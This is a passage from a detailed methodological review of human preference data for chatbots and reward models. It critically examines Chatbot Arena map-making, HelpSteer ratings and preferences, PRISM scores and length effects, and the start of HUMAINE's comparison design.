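The researchers first converted the votes into distances. If one chatbot beat another in 76 per cent of their contests, the distance between them was 0.76 − 0.50 = 0.26. If each won half, the distance was zero.

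Multidimensional scaling then placed each chatbot at a point on a map and moved the points until the distances between them matched the original distances as closely as possible. Stress, a measure of the remaining mismatch, was 0.27 with one dimension and 0.22 with two, and a third dimension lowered it by only 0.01. The researchers kept two dimensions. Distances on the two-dimensional map accounted for 89 per cent of the variance in the original distances.

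To name the directions on the map, they used property fitting. If x and y are a chatbot's coordinates and p is its score on some property, such as politeness, the method fits

p = b₀ + b₁x + b₂y

and draws an arrow in the direction (b₁, b₂), along which the property increases fastest. Six benchmark scores gave arrows in one broad direction, which the researchers called competence. Ten measures of friendly language gave arrows in another, which they called warmth.

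The distances measure how much two chatbots differ in appeal, not in character. Suppose one chatbot is warm and vague, another is cold and precise, and voters like them equally. Each wins half of their contests, so they share the same point on the map. Votes can reveal a second dimension only indirectly, when the win rates among several chatbots don't fit a single ranking of strength.

### One quality can produce two axes

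Converting win rates into distances can make stress drop from one dimension to two even when chatbots differ in only one quality, so the drop does not establish a second quality. Suppose three chatbots differ only in overall quality, with Bradley–Terry rewards of 2, 0 and −2. Each beats the next one down 88 per cent of the time, and the best beats the worst 98 per cent of the time. The distances are then 0.38 between neighbours and 0.48 between the best and the worst.

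If the three chatbots lay on a straight line, the best and worst would be 0.76 apart. They are only 0.48 apart, so fitting all three distances on the map requires placing the middle chatbot 0.29 to one side. With many chatbots, a simple ranking bends into an arch, which statisticians call the horseshoe effect.

The real votes show the same bend. GPT-4 beat Vicuna-13B 76 per cent of the time, and Vicuna-13B beat Llama-13B 81 per cent of the time. If all three models sit on a single scale of strength, these figures predict that GPT-4 would beat Llama-13B 93 per cent of the time, and it won 92 per cent. Other trios fit less well. The same calculation through PaLM 2 predicts that GPT-4 would beat Alpaca 80 per cent of the time, but it won 87 per cent. Chance could explain the difference, because PaLM 2 met each opponent only about 100 times on average.

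An arch would also explain the study's finding that warmth was highest in chatbots of moderate competence and lower at both extremes. On an arch, the second axis will appear to peak in the middle of the ranking, whatever it is labeled. The researchers found the warmth curve after rotating the map to line up with their two arrows, and compared it to a similar curve in how people perceive human traits.

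The original warmth scores show some of the same pattern. Claude-v1, one of the strongest chatbots, had the lowest score on four of the ten warmth measures, and Llama-13B, which lost to every other chatbot, had the lowest on three. So the curve may not be purely an effect of geometry, but this evidence comes from only two chatbots. A better test would fit the Bradley–Terry model first and look for a second dimension in the win rates it fails to predict.

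### Who measured warmth, and from how many points

The voters did not rate the chatbots' warmth or competence. The competence scores came from benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and a chatbot's scores on these can differ from how competent it seems in conversation. Llama-13B, for example, had the second-highest score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending to a scenario.

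The warmth scores came from three programs that analysed 54,642 of the chatbots' responses. One was trained on requests between Wikipedia editors to recognise politeness. Another was trained on Reddit comments to recognise emotions such as caring and gratitude. The third calculated the percentage of words that appeared on lists for positive emotion and affiliation.

The warmth arrow has weak support. There are thousands of votes, but each arrow depends on only 17 points, one per chatbot. With 17 points, an ordinary correlation has to reach 0.48 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. All six benchmarks exceed this, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.89, but only three of the ten warmth measures do: admiration (0.58), caring (0.54) and approval (0.52).

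Property fitting usually measures how well both coordinates together predict a property. The threshold is then 0.59, and no warmth measure reaches it. The warmth measures averaged 0.40, while random numbers would average about 0.32. The researchers gave a 95 per cent interval of 0.31 to 0.49 for their average, but it appears to reflect only variation among the ten measures, not the uncertainty from having so few chatbots.

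They also reported no significant correlation between warmth and competence across the chatbots (−0.25). With 17 data points, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.26, so this is little evidence that the two are independent.

Length could produce much of the same map. If voters favour longer responses and the chatbots differ in average length, length alone creates a ranking, and converting that ranking into distances bends it into two dimensions. Length could also lower some warmth scores. If a 100-word response contains three words of positive emotion, its score is 3 per cent. Adding 100 words of technical instructions reduces the score to 1.5 per cent, although the response is just as friendly.

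The researchers fitted only properties they had chosen to represent competence or warmth, so they did not test whether length could explain either direction. The conversations are public, so anyone could easily fit each chatbot's average word count as another property. If its arrow pointed the same way as competence, researchers could not separate length from competence using these votes. Even with word count included, 17 chatbots would be too few to estimate the effects of length, competence and warmth together with any precision.

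### Reasons inferred from votes

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, also used Chatbot Arena votes, but analysed them individually instead of averaging them for each chatbot. They showed GPT-4o the question, both responses and the winner for 18,319 votes, and asked for the most likely stylistic reasons for each choice. GPT-4o produced 4,469 different reasons and then grouped similar ones into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that applied to at least 1 per cent of the votes. The table gives the most common, and a vote could have several reasons.

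| Inferred reason | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 48.2% |
| Thoroughness | 39.2% |
| Accuracy | 28.5% |
| Conciseness | 15.3% |
| Relevance | 15.1% |
| Engagement | 11.2% |
| Innovation | 5.2% |

Most of these reasons are closer to competence than to warmth, which is consistent with the priority Wu and colleagues found. Engagement is the closest to warmth. The mix of reasons also reflects what people asked about, since technical subjects were common.

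GPT-4o formed the 21 categories by grouping reasons with similar meanings, not reasons that occur together, so the categories are not factors. Clarity and thoroughness could be separate categories and still load on one factor if the same responses tend to have both. Vodrahalli and colleagues call the categories a basis and report that they capture more than 89 per cent of the variation in preferences, but this figure is the share of the 4,469 reasons that fall into the 21 categories. It should not be compared with the variance explained by factors.

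To check the inferred reasons, the researchers gave 50 people 20 contests each and asked them to pick plausible reasons from a list. The participants picked GPT-4o's reason about 70 per cent of the time and "other reasons" 8 per cent of the time. This shows that the reasons make sense to other readers, but the original voters never explained their choices.

Two of the four most common reasons, thoroughness and conciseness, are obviously related to length. Because GPT-4o was given the winner, it could have labelled longer winners thorough and shorter ones concise even if the voters had chosen them for other reasons. When the researchers trained models on the votes labelled "concise", response length fell by 60 per cent, so that label is closely related to length, whatever the voters' reasons were.

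### More than two dimensions

The case for just two dimensions comes mainly from research on how people see one another. In theory, people need to know whether others mean them well (warmth) and whether those others can act on their intentions (competence). Connor et al. (2024) argue that the design of many earlier studies favoured finding these two dimensions. For example, researchers chose 39 of the 64 traits in a classic study so they could compare their results with earlier work on warm and cold people. Later researchers wrote rating scales specifically to measure warmth and competence.

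Connor et al. let people choose their own words instead. They showed 1,000 Facebook profile pictures to 2,188 people, who each saw 50 and gave three descriptions of the person in each picture. About 109 people described each picture. Connor et al. counted how often people applied each of the 500 most common descriptions to each picture, then ran a factor analysis with pictures as the rows. The factors therefore describe how pictures differ from one another, which is equivalent to response-level structure in ratings of language model responses.

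Parallel analysis suggested 14 factors, of which 13 were interpretable. Four of these correspond to sociability, morality, ability and assertiveness, the parts of warmth and competence that Koch and colleagues distinguish. These four accounted for about a third of the variance the factors explained. Another third came from gender, age and race. Most of the rest came from adventurousness, non-conformity, conservatism, stylishness, fitness and attractiveness.

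The researchers repeated the analysis on two halves of the pictures, described by different people, and extracted ten factors from each. Nine of the ten matched well between the halves, with congruence coefficients of 0.81 to 0.96, but race matched poorly, at 0.58. This was a harder test than the split of the chat models' questionnaire answers, because the halves shared no pictures. Conservatism did not clearly reappear, and fitness and attractiveness merged into other factors, so the exact number of factors is less certain than the finding that there are more than two.

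Free descriptions of strangers also reverse the order found for language models, with warmth mentioned more often than competence. Connor et al. used a version of the same dictionary as Wu and colleagues and counted about 112,000 uses of words for sociability or morality and about 60,000 for ability or assertiveness. The contrast supports the view that people look for different things in a language model than in a stranger, although the studies also differed in country, language and task.

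A defender of two dimensions could reply that many of the extra factors describe a person's appearance or social group, while warmth and competence are meant to explain how people evaluate each other. Both positions can be right, since describing what people notice may take many dimensions and predicting whether they approve may take only a few. Ratings on scales such as "helpful" and "caring" already express approval or disapproval, so they will tend to produce fewer factors than open descriptions would.

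Many of the 13 factors have no counterpart in a chatbot's response, which has no age or hairstyle. But responses have visible features of their own, such as length, lists and code, and readers would probably mention them if they could use any words they liked. In the photographs, "smiling" loaded on the sociability factor at 0.75, slightly above "friendly" at 0.72. People may infer friendliness from a smile, or they may simply be describing what they see, and the same ambiguity applies to length in responses.

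## HelpSteer: ratings and preferences for the same responses

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets contain people's ratings of single chat responses on several scales, which the adjective surveys and the Chatbot Arena votes lacked. The company built the datasets to train reward models, so the scales cover what its researchers thought made a response helpful. No scale measures friendliness or care, so a factor analysis of these ratings could not find a warmth factor, but it could still show how far people separate other qualities. For one of the datasets, the annotators also recorded which of two responses they preferred.

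### Five scales with written definitions

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) collected ratings of 37,120 responses written by a single language model. Each response had one annotator, who scored it from 0 to 4 on five scales, using a written definition of every score.

| Scale | A score of 0 | A score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | misses the essence of what the user wanted | fully matches the spirit of the request |
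| Correctness | is entirely wrong or irrelevant | is accurate, with no necessary detail missing |
| Coherence | makes no sense | is perfectly clear and consistent |
| Complexity | uses language a child could follow | uses the language of an expert |
| Verbosity | is as concise as possible | is particularly long or detailed for the prompt |

About 200 annotators in the United States rated the responses after a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. Their scores show how trained people apply definitions, which may differ from how ordinary readers react.

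Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used stronger and more varied models for *HelpSteer2* and had at least three people rate each response. The dataset has two responses to each of 10,681 prompts, most of them from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. If the first three helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people rated the response. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped responses whose helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. They and the company that supplied the annotators discarded about half of all annotations.

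Clearer guidelines and this filtering raised agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, from 0.47 to 0.79 on helpfulness and from 0.17 to 0.43 on coherence. A new group of raters would probably agree less, because the researchers selected ratings that agreed with each other. Some of the ratings they dropped may have reflected lasting differences in taste.

### One dimension or two

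The table shows how closely each scale, and the counted length of the response, correlated with helpfulness.

| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Number of characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Helpfulness, correctness and coherence look like one broad dimension of quality. In the first dataset, Wang and colleagues found that the other four scales together explained 73.0 per cent of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7 per cent (0.8525²), so the other three scales add almost nothing to the prediction. Yet coherence correlates with helpfulness at 0.63, which is possible only if coherence and correctness also correlate with each other, at about 0.7 to 0.8.

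Complexity and verbosity could form a second dimension that measures how elaborate a response is. If a single factor explained the correlations among all five scales, these two should correlate at only about 0.08 in HelpSteer and 0.01 in HelpSteer2, because both are weakly related to helpfulness. A much higher correlation would mean that a second factor is needed. The two papers report only four of the ten correlations among the scales, the ones with helpfulness, but the ratings are public, so anyone could calculate the rest.

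Even the full table would not be enough to determine the number of dimensions, because five scales can support at most two factors, and only two of the scales would measure a factor for elaborateness. Some of the correlation also comes from how the scales are defined. A response can score 4 for correctness only if it completes the task and leaves out no necessary detail, and such a response will nearly always be helpful.

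A halo effect probably adds to the overlap, with annotators who scored a response too high on one scale tending to do the same on the other. If kappa roughly measures the reliability of one rating, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a three-person average a reliability of about 0.92 for both helpfulness and correctness. If the errors on the two scales were unrelated, the averages could correlate at 0.92 at most, but they correlate at 0.94. The difference is small, but the true limit is likely lower than 0.92 because the filtering probably makes kappa too high.

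Coherence predicted helpfulness less strongly in the second dataset. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the stronger models, whose responses averaged 3.64 out of 4 for coherence and so had little room to differ.

### Rated verbosity and counted length

The guidelines define verbosity relative to the prompt, so two responses of the same length can get different scores. In one example from HelpSteer2, the user asks for a yes-or-no answer about whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The reply "No" scores 0 for verbosity. An eight-word sentence with the same meaning scores 2, the middle of the scale, and loses a point for helpfulness. An eight-word response would surely count as terse if the user had asked for a summary of a long report.

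HelpSteer2 annotators had to give long responses a high verbosity score whether the length came from repetition or useful detail. Their scores should therefore reflect displeasure less than ordinary judgements of wordiness do.

Rated verbosity still depends on actual length. Wang and colleagues trained a language model to produce responses with requested attribute scores, and raising the requested verbosity lengthened the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters. But average length tripled between the two datasets, from 497 to 1,493 characters, while average rated verbosity rose only from 1.53 to 2.00. The prompts also changed, and the newer ones may have required longer answers.

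The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 in the first dataset to 0.06 in the second, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that verbosity influenced the annotators less. A curved relationship, as in the earlier example of readers who prefer medium length, could produce the same drop without any change in the annotators. If responses are most helpful at a verbosity of 2, more verbose responses would usually have been more helpful in the first dataset, where the average verbosity was below 2. In the second dataset the average was exactly 2.00, so the rise in helpfulness below 2 and the fall above it would roughly cancel out. Comparing average helpfulness at each verbosity score would show whether this happened.

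### How a reward model learns from ratings

A regression reward model learns to predict the scores that people gave. In HelpSteer2, the training had four steps:

1. A language model processes the prompt and the response, and represents them as a long list of numbers at the end of the response.
2. A small added layer turns this list into five weighted sums, which are the predicted scores on the five scales.
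3. The software squares the difference between each prediction and the human score.
4. It adjusts the language model and the added layer to make these squared errors smaller, and goes through the whole dataset twice.

For example, the reply "No" has human scores of 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 0 for complexity and verbosity. If the model predicts 3, 4, 4, 1 and 2, the squared errors add up to 6. Verbosity accounts for 4 of the 6, so its prediction gets the largest correction.

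To rank responses, developers have to combine the five scores into one. Wang and colleagues searched for the weights that worked best on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 prompts, each paired with a better and a worse response. For their model with 70 billion parameters, the result was

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.4 × verbosity

With the human scores, "No" gets 7.6 and the eight-word sentence gets 6.7. The researchers tuned the weights on RewardBench, so the model's RewardBench score somewhat overstates its performance.

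Wang and colleagues argue that predicting verbosity separately helps the model distinguish length from quality. The negative weight does let developers penalise verbosity directly. But if annotators gave long responses higher helpfulness ratings because of their length, the model would learn to predict those higher ratings too.

### Ratings and preferences from the same people

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) released preferences between the paired responses in HelpSteer2. Annotators first rated both responses on the five scales, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both responses but could not declare a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar answers for each pair and rounded the result, so a preference of zero means the annotators were split.

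The preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. The same people gave both, so they may have raised this correlation by trying to be consistent.

Even so, in roughly one pair in five, one measure showed a difference between the responses and the other did not. When both responses had the same helpfulness score, people consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases, or about 12 per cent of all pairs. In another 7.4 per cent of pairs, the helpfulness scores differed but the overall preference was zero. A five-point scale is too coarse to record small differences, and Wang and colleagues attribute the zero preferences to disagreement among annotators.

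A Bradley–Terry reward model, which has one output instead of five, learns from such preferences. Wang and colleagues also used the strength of each preference, and in their best version they multiplied the loss by 1 for a slight preference, 2 for a clear one and 3 for a strong one. The model therefore learns most from pairs where people saw a large difference. If it scores the preferred response one point higher, for example, the loss is 0.31 for a slight preference and 0.94 for a strong one.

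Having ratings and preferences for the same responses allowed a fair comparison of the two. All the models in the table started from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five scales | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Preferences without strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences with strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with strength | 93.7 |
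| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

The best models from each kind of data were nearly tied, at 93.0 and 92.7. A score near 93 on a test of this size has a standard error of about half a point, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The four extra scales did not help a model pick the better response, which fits the close overlap between correctness and helpfulness.

Training on ratings and then on preferences gained 0.7 points over training on ratings alone. Extrapolation, which pushes the model's parameters further in the direction the second stage moved them, added another 0.4. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of data complement each other. The gain is small, however, and of the three versions of Bradley–Terry training, only the one that weighted the loss by the strength of the preference improved on the ratings model it started from.

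Ratings and preferences collected for different purposes are also not fully interchangeable. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that preferences derived from differences in ratings were less effective for training Bradley–Terry models than preferences collected directly.

The choice of starting model can matter more than the choice between ratings and preferences. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 smaller language models on the HelpSteer2 data. Replacing the usual Llama model with the best one of similar size improved scores by 3 to 14 per cent.

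### Written reasons and newer tests

NVIDIA's next preference dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), dropped the five scales. It contains preferences and short written reasons for 40,476 pairs of responses. The more than 6,400 annotators came from 77 countries and regions and included working programmers and people with science degrees. The prompts were in English and 13 other languages. The dataset covers far more kinds of request than its predecessors, but it has no separate scores to correlate. Annotators could mention any quality in their reasons, including kindness, but researchers would have to code those reasons before using them in a factor analysis.

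Wang and colleagues also stopped using RewardBench, the test used in the earlier comparison. The best models were scoring above 95 per cent, and formatting could reveal which of two solutions to some mathematics problems was better, because the better and worse solutions marked their final results differently. The near tie between ratings and preferences might not hold on a harder test. On RM-Bench, which varies length and formatting, the English reward model's accuracy fell from 84.6 to 59.8 per cent when the worse response was more verbose.

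Some newer reward models write a critique of a response before they score it. In HelpSteer2-Preference, a model trained to reproduce annotators' written reasons scored 88.1 on RewardBench, below the 90.0 of a model trained only to pick the better response. The approach had improved by 2025, when a model that averaged the scores from 32 critiques reached 85.5 per cent on RM-Bench, compared with 82.4 per cent for the best Bradley–Terry model. It also started from a different language model, one trained to reason before answering, so the critiques may not explain the whole difference. Even a single critique takes more than 100 times as much computation as a Bradley–Terry score.

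Other researchers still use the HelpSteer2 ratings. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one model jointly on preferences and ratings, with a separate output for each. They used it to pick the best of up to 405 responses to a prompt. Such heavy selection can favour responses that exploit flaws in the reward model, but the joint model's choices held up better than those of models trained on preferences alone. This was true even when the researchers used only its preference output, so the ratings seem to have improved the part of the model that both outputs share. Another reward model, rather than people, judged the quality of the chosen responses. When the researchers used the predicted ratings, they weighted all the attributes equally, which rewards verbosity, whereas the HelpSteer2 weights penalise it.

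Users differ in how much verbosity they want, and *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) treats the five attributes as targets that can vary, instead of combining them into one fixed reward. The five may also leave out much of what a particular user wants. In *PersonaFeedback* (2025), a benchmark for personalised responses, each attribute correlated at most weakly with which response people chose. A reward model estimated the attribute scores, so its errors could partly explain the weak correlations.

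## PRISM: people score answers to their own questions

In PRISM, people wrote their own prompts and scored the responses by their own standards, whereas HelpSteer's annotators applied written definitions to responses to other people's prompts. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, though the sample leans towards White, Western and educated people. All of them filled in a survey in late 2023 about what they want from a language model, and 1,396 went on to hold 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

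Each conversation had four steps:

1. The participant chose between a free topic, one related to their values and a controversial one, then wrote an opening prompt.
2. Up to four models responded, and the participant placed each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show the number.
3. The conversation continued with the model that scored highest. It gave two responses at each later turn, and the participant scored both.
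4. At the end, the participant rated the best response from the first turn on seven attributes, and said how much each attribute had mattered to the choice.

The seven attributes are factuality, fluency, helpfulness, creativity, safety, range of viewpoints, and fit with the participant's own values. None is about friendliness or care, so PRISM, like HelpSteer, can't produce a warmth factor. Seven scales could also support at most three factors. Participants rated the attributes only for a response they had already put first, which leaves out most of the weak responses.

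### One rater for each response

Most responses in PRISM have a single rater, who also wrote the prompt. If one person gives 90 to a response about abortion and another gives 60 to a recipe, the gap could come from differences in the responses, in how generously the two people rate, or in the requests. Without several people's ratings of the same response to average, the reliability of its score is unknown.

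Some participants did ask nearly the same question. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences still differed when they asked the same thing. But participants did not all see responses from the same models, so even these cases don't cleanly separate differences between raters from differences between responses.

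PRISM is better suited to comparisons within one conversation. The same person scored up to four responses to the same prompt, so the prompt and the person's general strictness cancel out. Individual tastes and mistakes still affect each score, but they matter less to an estimate of a feature's average effect over thousands of conversations.

### What goes with a higher score

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, the October 2026 reanalysis, makes this comparison for 29,347 first-turn responses. Its regression has the form

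score = conversation + model + position + Σ βₖ × featureₖ + error

The first three terms account for the average score of each conversation, model and screen position. The researchers computed 12 features from the text. Seven stand in for the surveyed attributes. For example, relevance stands in for helpfulness and measures how close a response is in meaning to the prompt. The other five were not covered by the survey and include length, measured as the logarithm of the word count.

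| Feature | Score points per extra standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.69 |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 |
| Coherence (no cut-offs or repetition) | 1.58 |
| Similarity to the participant's self-description | 0.83 |
| Phrases about other viewpoints | 0.65 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.19 |
| Praise and validation, such as "great question" | 0.09 |
| Caution phrases | 0.05 |
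| Variety of vocabulary | −0.07 |
| Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | −0.51 |
| Refusals and disclaimers, such as "as an AI" | −2.14 |

Length has the largest coefficient, but it leaves most of the variation in scores within a conversation unexplained. These scores typically span 52 points. The model and screen position alone explain 19.5 per cent of the variance, and adding all 12 features raises this to 25.6 per cent.

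The two features closest to warmth, positive sentiment and validation, had almost no relation to the score. This is only weak evidence that people were indifferent to warmth, because a response can be kind without using any phrase on the researchers' list, and controlling for the model removes the effect of any difference in warmth between models.

Kirk and colleagues tried to keep length from affecting the ratings by telling the models to write no more than 50 words. The models often exceeded this limit, and the median response in the reanalysis has 57 words. In their own regression, Kirk and colleagues also found higher scores for responses with more characters and lower scores for refusals, but the features they tested explained only 6 per cent of the variance.

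The later turns provide a stricter comparison, because one model wrote both responses. Length still had a coefficient of 1.84, relevance 1.12 and refusal language −0.81, so differences in training between models can't fully explain why longer responses score higher. The weights from the first turn predicted the higher-scoring response in 54.8 per cent of 17,908 later pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Two responses from the same model are usually similar, which leaves less difference for any feature to predict.

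### What the extra words may stand for

These results are associations, because the study did not vary response length experimentally. In a response of about 57 words, a few more words may add an example or finish an explanation that the participant needed. The output limit cut off 12.9 per cent of the responses mid-sentence.

The regression includes only rough proxies for content. The proxy for factuality counts numbers and capitalised words, and it had almost no association (0.01) with how factual and informative people found the response. The estimated effect of length can therefore include some of the effect of content.

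The length coefficient also depended on the request. It was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in those on a free topic, and it rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length. A fixed preference for longer responses would not vary this way. Long or contested questions call for fuller responses, so part of the length effect is probably an effect of content, although people may also rely more on length when a response is hard to judge.

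Participants' comments suggest that some care about length itself. After each conversation, they wrote freely about what was good and bad. Using search rules, the researchers found requests for shorter responses from 7 per cent of participants, and for longer or more detailed ones from 24 per cent. People who asked for shorter responses in their other conversations rewarded length less. The regression estimates that someone who did so in all of them would give length 6.16 points less weight than someone who never made either request, enough to cancel the average effect. This is an extrapolation, because hardly anyone asked that consistently.

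The link also held when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, but comments on a conversation had no detectable relation to the scores in that same conversation. The rules identified only about a fifth of the relevant requests. A person who asks for more detail wants content as well as length, so the comments do not fully separate the two.

People differed in how much they rewarded length. In the reanalysis, the average weight on length was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17, after adjusting for how widely each person spread their scores. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9 per cent of people give longer responses lower scores. The median person had six conversations, which is too few to identify who these people are. Estimates of a person's length weight from two halves of their conversations correlated at only 0.02.

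### Seven attributes, mostly one dimension

Longer responses also tended to get higher attribute ratings. The association with length was 0.16 for factuality and 0.15 for the range of viewpoints. Length could make these two ratings correlate, but only by about 0.02 (0.16 × 0.15), far too little to create a factor. The true effect may be larger, because people rated only their favourite responses, which were often the longer ones, so the rated responses varied less in length.

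The ratings look very different when averaged by model. Across the 21 models, the average ratings for different attributes correlated at 0.92, which implies that a single dimension accounts for about 93 per cent of their variance. At this level, the ratings mostly reflect how good people found each model overall.

A halo effect shared by all the raters could produce this pattern. But the 21 models ranged from weak to strong, so real differences in quality could also have raised or lowered the scores on all seven attributes together.

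The small remainder still contains information. After the researchers removed the common dimension, what was left of each attribute correlated at 0.40 to 0.72 between two halves of the raters. The raters evidently agreed to some extent that certain models were, for example, more factual than their overall quality would suggest.

### What people say they want and what they reward

In the survey, nearly everyone said that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings of 87 to 90 out of 100. People disagreed much more about how important it was for a model to reflect their own values, which had an average rating of 54. Kirk and colleagues found that the importance ratings formed two clusters, with factuality, fluency and helpfulness in one and values, creativity and range of viewpoints in the other. These clusters are a rater-level structure because they describe what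 people want from models in general, not how they perceive a response.

The reanalysis tests whether people reward the attributes they call important. It lets the weight on each attribute vary with the person's stated priority:

weight = β + γ × priority

A positive γ means that people who give an attribute higher priority also reward it more. With the text stand-ins, the average γ across the seven attributes was 0.09 (95 per cent interval −0.08 to 0.25). People who prioritised factuality, for instance, did not detectably favour responses with more numbers and names.

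The result changed when the researchers measured each attribute by how other participants had perceived the model. People who cared about factuality gave higher scores to models that others found factual. The average γ was 0.93, and it fell to −0.06 when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong attribute.

At least part of the apparent gap between what people say they value and what they score highly therefore comes from poor measurement of the attributes. The perceived attributes may also have worked better because they average many people's ratings, which makes them less noisy than a single text feature.

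The relative importance that people said they gave to the seven attributes had no detectable relation to how much they rewarded length. The reasons they gave for their choices were associated with the attributes they perceived (a standardised association of 0.55) but barely with length (0.03). However, the list of possible reasons did not include length, so participants who chose a response for its length had no way to say so there.

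Knowing a person's priorities did not help predict their choices either. A model trained on everyone's scores put 65.8 per cent of pairs in the right order. The most useful kinds of personal information the researchers tried, such as a person's comments on their other conversations, raised this by only 0.13 percentage points.

### Different scores for identical responses

Some of the variation in PRISM scores can't come from the responses. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 44 cases in which a person gave the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. The gaps averaged 35 points and reached 90. One participant wrote "Hello" and gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 89 and 15 to the same accurate answer about whether a geocache can go underground.

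Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no settled preference to report. They classify 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, where someone gives a score only because the task requires one. They classify another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, one person gave a neutral response about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, and may have found it balanced one time and evasive the next. The researchers attribute four of the remaining cases to confusion or careless reading and one to a real but unsettled view.

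The same person gave both scores, so these cases can't come from disagreement between people or from some raters being stricter than others. Different prompts can't explain them either, although the earlier conversation may have differed.

The same person may still have used the slider differently at different times. Participants scored responses side by side, so an ordinary greeting might get 100 next to three broken responses and 10 next to three charming ones. That person would have clear preferences between responses but no fixed scale. A few of the published examples also look like later turns, where one model wrote both responses. If the two responses were identical, the participant may have scored both copies on one screen. Four of the examples include a score of exactly 50, which could mean the participant left the slider near the middle. The data are public, so researchers could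 check what else was on the screen each time.

The classification also depends on judgements about the content. Eighteen of the 44 cases involve greetings, thanks and similar small talk. Ghafouri and colleagues counted all of these as non-attitudes because they could see no plausible preference behind such different scores. People have less reason to think hard about a greeting than about advice they need, so unstable scores for small talk may be weak evidence of how people score more substantial responses.

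The 44 cases also don't show how common the problem is, because the count leaves out repeated responses that got similar scores. In a wider search, Ghafouri and colleagues compared 683 pairs of ratings by the same person for nearly identical prompts. They report that 20 per cent of the pairs differed by 15 points or more, and that the average gap across all pairs was 23.7 points. These figures are hard to reconcile, because even if the other 80 per cent of pairs all differed by 14 points, the 20 per cent would need an average gap of about 63 points, well above the 35 in the strictest cases.

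If this noise is unrelated to length, it lowers the share of variance that length can explain but leaves the average length coefficient unchanged. Constructed preferences could instead make length matter most where preferences are weakest, because people with no firm view may judge by what is easiest to see.

### Reasoning, compassion and a missing control for length

In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) used PRISM to study qualities closer to warmth. They ran the first-turn responses through Google's Perspective API, which estimates how likely a text is to show qualities such as compassion or respect. Its estimates for reasoning and nuance correlated at about 0.9, so the researchers multiplied them to make one variable. They used all the qualities together to predict which response got the highest score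 in a conversation and, separately, the logarithm of each score.

| Quality | Coefficient for highest score | Coefficient for log score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and nuance | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| Curiosity | 0.32 | −0.16 |
| Compassion | −0.10 | 0.18 |
| Respect | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| Personal stories | −0.44 | −0.65 |

Reasoning and nuance were the strongest predictor of both outcomes. Kyrychenko and colleagues report that a 10-percentage-point rise in their probability increased the odds of the highest score by 18 per cent. The coefficient implies about 11 per cent, because a rise of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e^0.104.

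Compassion had a small positive association with the score but no clear association with coming first. It may have been irrelevant to many prompts, since more than half of the conversations were about values or controversial topics. The tool's estimates are also not the same as a participant's own sense of being cared for.

These regressions adjusted for the person, the conversation and the model, but not for length. A longer response has more room for reasons and other points of view, and the tool's definition of nuance mentions useful detail and context. Some of the apparent preference for reasoning could therefore be a preference for length, or for other content that comes with it. Adding word count to the regressions would show how much the two preferences overlap.

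One pattern hints that the reasoning estimate and the word count overlap a good deal. Participants who wanted a model to reflect their values gave less weight to reasoning and nuance than others did. In the October 2026 reanalysis, people who rated reflecting their values as more important also gave less weight to length. The two measures may capture much the same property of a response, or these participants may care less about both reasoning and length.

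## HUMAINE: five comparison questions and one dominant factor

PRISM participants scored single responses. In HUMAINE, people hold a whole conversation with two models at once and then compare them. Prolific, a company that supplies participants for research, runs the study. Each comparison has four steps:

1. The participant picks a topic from their own life and types into one box, which sends every message to two anonymous models.
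2. The responses appear side by side, and the conversation continues for at least three turns.
3. The participant says which model did better, or calls a tie, on each of four dimensions.
4. The participant names an overall winner or calls a tie.

| Dimension | What the question covers |
|---|---|
| Core task performance and reasoning | getting the task done, sound reasoning |
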